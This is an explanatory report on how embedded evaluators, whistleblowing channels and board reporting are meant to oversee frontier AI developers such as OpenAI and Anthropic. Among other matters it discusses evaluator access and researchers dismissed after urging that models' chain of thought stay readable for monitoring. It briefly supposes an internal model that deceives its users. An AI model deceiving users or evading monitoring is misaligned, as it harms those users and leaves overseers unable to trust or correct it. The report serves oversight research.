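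Apollo can publish what approved employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes. If an engineer mentioned that nobody tested a filter before launch, Apollo would need to find that in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and employees with grudges, but the more damaging a remark is, the less reason OpenAI has to confirm it.

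Apollo Research will place a six-person team inside OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which helps readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one. But disclosing the limits doesn't remove them. OpenAI has agreed not to hide data just because it looks bad, but it may still withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

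Transluce has narrower access to OpenAI than METR has to Anthropic, but it has the best published route to a board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, which gives it a source besides management's briefings. A checker should still ask who sends the findings and whether management can delay them. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it starts with its contact at the company and can then go to executives and the committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

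The committee will also learn more than the public. Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results. Directors could therefore read that an internal model deceives its users, while the public report covers only released models. This arrangement is workable for a board, but outsiders can't check whether the directors acted on what they read.

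### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics quickly accused OpenAI of retreating from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators after the Hugging Face attack, so he knew how such access worked, though he also had a grievance against the company.

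OpenAI replied to Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to people who weren't on the approved list. It did not claim that assessors had the same access as employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of resources, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, each provided depending on what an assessment needs.

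The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access. Transluce wrote that its access isn't comparable, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. It is less certain whether OpenAI has abandoned the promise, because a company can start small and expand later. Mowshowitz welcomed the program as useful and voluntary but insisted that it fell short. He was also bothered that OpenAI tied the program to its commitments under a White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge.

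Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Those disclosures will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than anything either side said in November. In the meantime, a checker can ask to see the approved list of staff, which is much more useful if it includes the people who ran the tests rather than just their managers.

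### Google, Meta and xAI

No known published terms show that Google, Meta or xAI has placed outside evaluators inside the company. METR covered Google and Meta in its Frontier Risk Report, but it tested what the companies supplied and didn't embed evaluators at either.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) among the companies that pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is so general that a company could keep it by hiring an accounting firm to read its policies. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have expressed general support for embedded evaluators. Until one of these companies publishes access and redaction terms, a checker should mark most of the ten as unknown.

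### Whether six people are enough

METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo will have six at OpenAI. An obvious objection is that six people can't watch a frontier developer. METR needed eleven weeks to investigate how fast Anthropic's research was progressing, only one of the questions an embedded team might face. Charnock and colleagues criticized the exercises earlier in 2026 for using few evaluators for short periods, and they want embedded teams to cover at least monitoring, security controls and alignment.

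Apollo's team of six is still a large increase. The three investigators at OpenAI had at most 18 person-days on site, while Apollo's team will have around 500 if everyone works full time for four months. But more people help only if they have access to the evidence. Twenty evaluators who may speak only to approved staff could learn less than two who can speak to anyone.

Whether the number is sufficient also depends on the question. Six people could find out whether adverse findings reach the board, though they couldn't establish that nothing has gone wrong anywhere in the company. Two of them might pick twenty adverse findings at random from the test logs, follow each through every draft and summary, and compare the final versions with the directors' papers. If the numbers had been dropped from eight of the twenty, that would be enough to show that the board had a serious problem, without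 anyone reading every log. The evaluators would have to choose the sample themselves and see the board papers, and none of the published terms clearly promises this.

A bigger team wouldn't fix weak tests either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it's very hard to ensure that test results are informative beyond the specific settings in which a model is tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University and one of Charnock's co-authors, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Embedded evaluators can see more of what a company knows, but the company's own tests may have missed the danger.

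### Who should choose and pay the evaluator

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to commission pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial of what happens when plants no longer choose and pay their auditors. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on the trial, which covered 473 plants.

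A lottery placed about half the plants under new rules, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned each plant under the new rules an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians returned to some plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, the assigned auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. False readings tended to fall just under the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, and the heaviest polluters cut theirs the most.

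This is much stronger evidence than the Boeing survey, because the lottery made the two groups of plants comparable and the repeat measurements showed which reports were true. But the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment, random assignment or the fear of a second visit. A developer that only moved its evaluators' fees into a common fund shouldn't expect the same 80% drop in false reports.

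Some AI evaluations are also harder to check than smoke measurements. A second team could rerun the practice network test and count the successes, as the technicians in Gujarat measured the smoke again, but it couldn't settle as clearly whether the risk from a misaligned model is "low" or "very low". Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random. Few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and random assignment might send a biosecurity group to inspect training code. The law required the plants to undergo audits, whereas a developer can still tell an embedded evaluator to leave.

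Payment may be a smaller problem for nonprofit evaluators than management's power to choose them. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, so a central fund would change little about its position, but it needs OpenAI's permission to return in 2027. The pilot therefore supports taking the choice of evaluator away from management more than it supports changing who pays. A board committee could do this now by choosing from several qualified organizations itself, fixing the length of the engagement in advance, and hiring another evaluator to repeat a random sample of the tests.

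## Hearing employees without their managers

Embedded evaluators learn little from employees they aren't allowed to speak to, so a checker also needs to know how employees can report problems themselves. A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger outside the management line, to the board, an authority or the public. The tester with the practice network would be a whistleblower if she told a board member that the summary of her report left out its numbers. If she only argued with her team lead, she would be doing her ordinary job, though he could still punish her for it.

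### Five ways around a manager

| Route | Who receives the report | Who investigates | What protects the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | Usually compliance or legal staff | The same staff, or a team they choose | Anonymity, company policy and, for some workers, the law |
| Board member | One director | Whoever the director asks | Company policy, and the law in some cases |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside organization's staff | The evaluator, within the limits of its contract | Mostly the company's promises |
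| Authority | For example, California's Attorney General | The authority, using its legal powers | Whistleblower law, if the worker and the report qualify |
| Press | A journalist | The journalist, who can't demand documents | The journalist's discretion and very little law |

Directors can act faster than anyone else on the list, but a worker who writes to them usually has to give her name. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo about weak protection against espionage. By his account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the human resources department then gave him an official warning for sending it. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

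Reaching the board doesn't guarantee a response either. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission that an image generator was producing violent content alongside images of children. Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes, as Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025) recount in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*.

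An embedded evaluator can understand a technical complaint immediately, but may have to involve the company before talking to anyone not on its approved list. An authority can demand documents and go to court. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A worker who reports OpenAI to Bonta's office is therefore talking to people who are already suing the company.

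### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI (2026) revised its *Raising Concerns Policy* on January 12, 2026. The policy separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns" and handles them very differently.

Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, or endangering people in the workplace. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator who gathers documents and interviews people, and normally gives the reporter an update within 30 days.

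An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could cause harm. The Compliance team reviews it with subject experts and tries to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. That is the right question for someone worried that an adverse finding has been lost. But OpenAI states that this review isn't a formal investigation, and sets no deadline for it. Compliance may conclude that the concern is about a business decision that the appropriate people have already made.

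If the tester reported a safety concern, Compliance might ask the executive who runs the launch whether she knew about the network attacks. The executive could truthfully answer that she did and had arranged a filter, and the published process wouldn't require anyone to check whether the filter had been tested. The tester might do better to report misconduct, which includes intentional violations of OpenAI's own AI safety policies, but then the tester would have to suspect someone of acting on purpose. A checker should ask how many reports Compliance moved between the safety concern and misconduct categories, and why.

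Anthropic's published arrangements are narrower. Its *Voluntary Commitments* page lists an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has also published a policy on how the anonymous channel works. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for better reporting systems, pointed out that this wasn't a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it hadn't made public.

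| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What can people report? | Misconduct and any AI safety concern | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who can use the channel? | Employees, interns, agents and the extended workforce | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners and evaluators |
| Can they stay anonymous? | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Yes, through software from NAVEX |
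| Who receives a safety report? | Compliance | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who doesn't report to the officer |
| How soon must someone respond? | No deadline for safety concerns | Unknown |
| Does the board see the report? | "As appropriate" | Unknown |

Anthropic's anonymous channel is for reporting violations of the policy, so an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak has nothing to report through it. She could raise her concern in the general forum, but her colleagues might see who raised it. OpenAI accepts a wider range of concerns but promises little about what it will do with them.

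Google has published less. It told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that its code of conduct was public and that several internal policies covered whistleblowing, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

### Lawyers, compliance staff and the board

A company's lawyers represent the company, not the employee who contacts them. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized OpenAI for running its reporting channels through its legal team, which would defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. OpenAI's policy now puts Compliance in charge of the hotline, although employees can still report misconduct to Legal. The policy doesn't show whether the head of Compliance reports to the company's top lawyer, in which case the conflict of interest would remain.

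Lawyers can also limit who sees a report, since even METR's staff at Anthropic can't read legally privileged documents. At OpenAI, a complaint about the flawed test environment could now become evidence in California's lawsuit, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to control who reads it. But a good lawyer will also tell an angry manager not to punish the person who complained.

Under OpenAI's published policy, Compliance screens safety concerns before any reach the board, deciding whether to send each one to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. In misconduct cases, the investigator reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome, and OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough. The older version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), promised a process for sending certain categories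 of misconduct directly to the Audit Committee. It also prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously. The current policy instead says that OpenAI can't access the metadata that would identify them.

US law gives directors a more direct route to complaints about accounting. At listed companies, which now include Anthropic, the audit committee must give employees a way to submit these complaints confidentially and anonymously. A board could do the same for safety by letting the chair of its safety committee read every hotline report as it arrives. Compliance could still investigate the reports but could no longer decide which ones the chair sees.

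Employees can't rely on a policy alone. AIWI points out that in most cases a policy creates no right they can enforce in court. US technology companies also usually reserve the right to dismiss people at will. AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people may try their employer first, though, so this doesn't prove that internal reports are riskier than external ones.

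### The agreements of 2024 and the "Right to Warn"

Employees had fewer protections in 2024, when OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticizing the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

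Kokotajlo's dispute was over non-disparagement (a promise not to criticize), while a second dispute that summer was over non-disclosure (a promise to keep secrets). Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Transformer reports that the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. One whistleblower said the agreements sent the message that the company didn't want employees talking to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make legally protected disclosures. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Sam Altman on August 1 that the agreements might be stifling such disclosures.

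Anthropic had also used some non-disparagement agreements. One of its co-founders wrote that the company wouldn't enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* sets out what they asked for:

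- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization
- a culture of open criticism
- no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed

OpenAI replied that staff already had an anonymous hotline and question sessions with the board. It published its whistleblowing policy that October. Under the current version, workers may report to an authority without informing OpenAI first, which settles much of the dispute with the SEC whistleblowers. In announcing the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) explained that it still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. It hasn't accepted the letter's claim that people should be free to publish confidential information when everything else fails.

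### What the law protects in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester qualifies, but a product designer who overhears that the retest failed probably doesn't. Contractors don't qualify. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly, as Transformer notes.

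An employee in one of these jobs can report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, if she has reasonable grounds to believe it exists. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A large developer violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own published safety framework. The law protects the employee if she tells the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't mention journalists or evaluators such as METR.

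SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This is the strongest published guarantee that directors will hear from employees, but a quarter is much longer than the eleven days the tester has before her launch.

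OpenAI's policy on safety concerns doesn't mention monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, though another OpenAI document may cover them. A checker should ask for the last two quarterly packets and find out whether the directors received the reports themselves or a summary.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the employer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule helps employees because they rarely have access to the messages in which managers discussed them.

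The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including former employees, contractors, suppliers and job applicants. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in the areas it lists, and the EU's AI Act added breaches of its own rules to that list from August 2, 2026. The country appendix to OpenAI's policy says EU law may also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if they already reported the problem and no one took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

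In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions through a secure inbox. A tester in San Francisco could also use the tool, but might find it hard to enforce European protections against an American employer.

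### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal. SB 53 goes further than most by also covering catastrophic dangers that violate no rule, but it still leaves gaps.

If the tester's limit of five successes appears in the company's published framework, launching without the extra safeguards may violate SB 53, so the law protects her when she reports it. If the limit appears only in an internal launch checklist, she would have to show reasonable grounds to believe in a catastrophic danger, and six successes in a practice network may not be enough. A colleague who thinks the company is following its framework but relying on a misleading result, because the test is too easy, would also have to show such grounds.

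The part of the law on catastrophic risk does not cover smaller harms. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns played no part. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. General employment law might help her if the product broke some other rule.

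SB 53's protections also leave out contractors, which is a large gap. A contractor who had noticed that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off would not have been a covered employee, although one in the EU might have had some protection.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would close part of the gap by protecting current and former employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Senator Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

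The Great American AI Act, a separate discussion draft in the House, also includes whistleblower protections. It would override state rules on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Employees would therefore need to know whether SB 53's protections still applied before relying on them.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

At the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Sinkewicz (2026) relayed it on October 1 in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. A later Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes the months before the firings.

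The three wanted developers to preserve the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning, because people can read it for signs of misbehavior. Over the summer they worried about new designs that would reason for longer and write down less. By August, Balesni and others had drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

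Greenblatt took part in the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for it, argued inside the company that METR wasn't getting enough access. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Wang and staff from other developers had signed a letter calling for slower AI development.

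On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

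OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR, in a story KJZZ carried as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the three researchers had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In its October 9 statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI referred to a breach beyond what the researchers had described. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it agreed that preserving the ability to monitor models requires an industry-wide commitment. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

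The researchers say they never received a written explanation and never shared confidential information with outsiders. Korbak said OpenAI told him only that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organizations. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

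Wang gave a different reason. She said OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes, according to her post in Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, but didn't say publicly what the problem was.

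Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three after a leak investigation, that some of them exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt, or that Korbak's work included talking to METR. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

Rob Wiblin told his podcast listeners that the different explanations made the dismissals look like a pretext. But three people can break different rules, and an employer may have legal reasons not to publish the details. Since January, OpenAI's policy had listed using unapproved communication channels as an example of misconduct. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. If no copies survive, OpenAI can't show what the messages contained, and the researchers can't show that they were harmless.

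The policy also lists Global Security Investigations, the team that questioned the three, among the places where workers can report misconduct. Employees who remember that team asking for their colleagues' phones may not want to report anything to it.

SB 53 may not protect the researchers for what they told Greenblatt or METR, since neither is an authority or a superior. It might protect them for raising concerns with managers, if those concerns were about a catastrophic danger and the researchers held jobs the law covers. A court would then ask whether the concerns contributed to the dismissals, which the two sides dispute.

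On October 8 the researchers released a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor models, to keep allowing open discussion with outside researchers, and to keep its promise to embed evaluators. They also asked for written rules on how employees may work with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess", a line thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. They wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture" at the company, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*.

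Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is secondhand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, and no published survey confirms it. thezvi observed that people still at OpenAI hadn't commented on the dismissals, which could mean they were afraid or just following the usual rules on personnel matters. OpenAI said many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organizations.

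Understanding AI points out that remaining employees can't tell whether the dismissals were retaliation, because OpenAI would deny it either way. Fear could therefore spread even if the dismissals were justified. That would weaken the embedded assessments OpenAI announced in November, because the evaluators depend on what employees are willing to tell them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on October 31 that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

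The Safety and Security Committee could do more to settle the matter than further public statements. It could have an outside lawyer who does no other work for OpenAI read the investigation file, question both sides and publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets. It could also publish the rules on outside contact now, whoever is right about the dismissals.

### Do such channels work?

No published study measures how well whistleblowing channels work at AI developers. The best evidence comes from research on corporate fraud, where investigators can establish afterwards what happened.

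In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. By their count, employees exposed 17% of the cases, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Cortese and colleagues cite figures showing that whistleblowers found 43% of fraud at private corporations and auditors 19%, but those figures come from an advocacy group, the National Whistleblower Center.

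Of the employees whom Dyck, Morse and Zingales could name as having exposed fraud, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where people who reveal fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, but only 14% in other industries. AI safety researchers usually can't expect such a reward, and may risk losing a lot of equity.

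The study covers only frauds that became public. If an employee used a hotline and the company quietly fixed the problem, the case is not in the sample. The study therefore shows that employees know things auditors miss, but it can't measure how often internal channels succeed.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed more than a million internal reports from roughly a thousand listed US companies. The records came from NAVEX, whose software Anthropic now uses. Companies whose employees used the system more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. In an early version of the study, a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% lower settlement costs over three years.

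This is good evidence that a busy hotline is not a sign of a bad company. It is weaker evidence that the hotline prevented the lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Most hotline reports concern personnel matters, theft or accounting, which a compliance officer can judge without a technical background, but few could decide alone whether a test of a model's hacking ability was too easy.

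### Ways to test a channel

A board can test its hotline with a trial report. The safety committee writes a realistic complaint, for example that a test found six successes when the limit was five and that the summary omitted both numbers. Someone submits it anonymously, and the committee checks what reaches the directors. If they receive only "a question about testing methods", the hotline is dropping important details, just as the management line does. The staff who run the hotline should know that trials happen, but not when. Another trial report should accuse the person who normally receives reports, to check whether the system sends it to someone else.

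For both test reports and real ones, the committee should record when Compliance acknowledged the report, when an expert first read it, and when a director saw it. It should look at the slowest real cases as well as the average, since one ignored warning can matter more than fifty quick replies about expenses. It should also compare each time with the launch calendar, because a 30-day response is reasonable for an expenses complaint but useless for a warning about a launch next week.

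The number of reports means little by itself, because a hotline may receive none either because the company has no problems or because its employees are afraid to report them. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wants companies to publish how often people use their channels and how each case ended. When Transformer interviewed him, OpenAI hadn't committed to doing so.

Anonymous staff surveys can reach people who never reported anything. They should ask whether an employee has kept a safety concern to herself in the past year, whether she thinks the hotline would protect her identity, and whether she would speak frankly to an outside evaluator. Asking only whether employees know how to complain isn't enough, since nearly everyone at Boeing did and undue pressure was still common. An outside firm should run the survey and combine small teams in the results, because managers can easily guess who wrote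 what in a team of five. OpenAI could compare the answers with any survey it ran before October 2026, and that comparison would be much better evidence of a chilling effect than what either side has said so far.

The board should also track what happens to employees who give their names. A year after each report, it can check whether the employee still works at the company and compare her pay, performance rating and duties with those of similar colleagues who didn't report. One departure proves little, but if most employees who used the channel have left, their colleagues will have noticed before the board does.

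## Tracing whether findings reached the decision makers

Surveys and hotline records can show whether employees are willing to speak. A board also needs to know what happened to the findings employees have already written down. A checker can learn this by tracing individual findings through the company's files. Outsiders can do this only in part, for cases that leaks, lawsuits and company apologies have made public.

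### How to trace a finding

The checker should start with the test records, because some findings may have been cut before the safety report was finished. She lists every result that crossed a limit or that a tester flagged, then picks some at random to trace. For each one, she notes the model version, test name, date and score, so that she can recognize the result if later documents use another name for it.

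She then collects every later version: the tester's draft, the comments on it, the summary, the launch checklist, the slides, and any chat messages that passed the result on. Searching for the score itself, such as "6 of 40", works well because people who copy it rarely rewrite it. She usually needs to look hardest at the point where the number stops appearing.

For each version she records the date, the author, the recipients and the changes in wording. She should take the date from the file's history, since anyone can type a date on a cover page. A log of who opened the file, if the system keeps one, is better evidence of who saw it than a distribution list. Changes to numbers, limits and expressions of doubt matter most.

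A change may be correct, so the checker looks for evidence that arrived between the two versions. In the practice network example, the team lead would have been right to lower the count if he had received a repeat test with only four successes. If he received no new evidence, the new wording was his opinion, and the checker should ask him to defend it. She should also record changes that make a finding look worse, because a tester who wants a delay can exaggerate too.

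Some steps leave no document. In the example, the chief executive heard about the network attacks in conversation, so the checker has to interview both people in that conversation, separately and soon, and note that the evidence for that step is their recollection.

She then compares the last version with the board paper and the decision. A board paper dated after the launch can't have influenced the decision to launch. If the minutes record an approval but don't mention cyberattacks, the directors may not have discussed them, although minutes are often brief. If the directors had both numbers and approved the launch anyway, the finding reached them, and she needs to see their reasons.

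Each finding gets one of five results: it arrived intact, arrived weakened, arrived too late, never arrived, or can't be traced. Untraceable findings need their own count, or a company with poor records will look as good as one that delivers everything.

It also helps to trace a few decisions backward, by asking each decision maker what they had read or heard and following that to its source. This catches information passed on informally, such as a director hearing about the six successes over lunch. But it misses every finding that never reached a decision maker, so it can't replace the forward trace.

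### Grading the public evidence

Outsiders almost never see the intermediate versions of a safety report, so they have to rely on weaker evidence. A dated document is good evidence that someone sent a message, though the recipient may not have read it. A witness under oath risks a penalty for lying, but may be recalling a conversation from years ago. Company statements are often precise about dates, and employees who know better can contradict them, but the company chooses what to include. An unnamed source is the hardest to assess, but is much more convincing if the reporter has seen the messages. One news article can contain all four kinds of evidence, so it is best to grade each claim separately.

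### What OpenAI's board was told in 2023

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples at the time. A 2025 article in The Atlantic, quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. It reported that the directors had found Altman hadn't been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said on a podcast in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

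In May 2026, the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI included a sworn video deposition from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

Murati took part in the conversation, which makes her a better witness than someone who heard about it later, but she also runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Her testimony is about what Altman told an executive, so it doesn't establish what he told the directors.

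If she is right, the false information passed down the management line and could have prevented a review. There would then have been no adverse finding to send to the board, and a checker who started from the test records could miss the problem. The checker should therefore also list every model the company launched and ask for the review of each one. If someone claims a model was exempt, the checker should ask for the lawyers' written advice.

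OpenAI's main answer is a review that the law firm WilmerHale finished in March 2024. According to the company's summary, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. OpenAI published the summary without the underlying evidence.

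The summary and the directors' account could both be true. The directors could have lost trust in Altman because of what he told them about safety reviews without believing that any particular product was dangerous. A checker would settle this by comparing the safety board's records with the papers and emails the directors received on the same launches.

### Security warnings that reached the directors

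In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the technical details of its models. Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), relying on two people who knew about the incident, reports that executives told the staff and the board that April. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker hadn't taken data about users or partners. They didn't tell the FBI either, because they saw no threat to national security.

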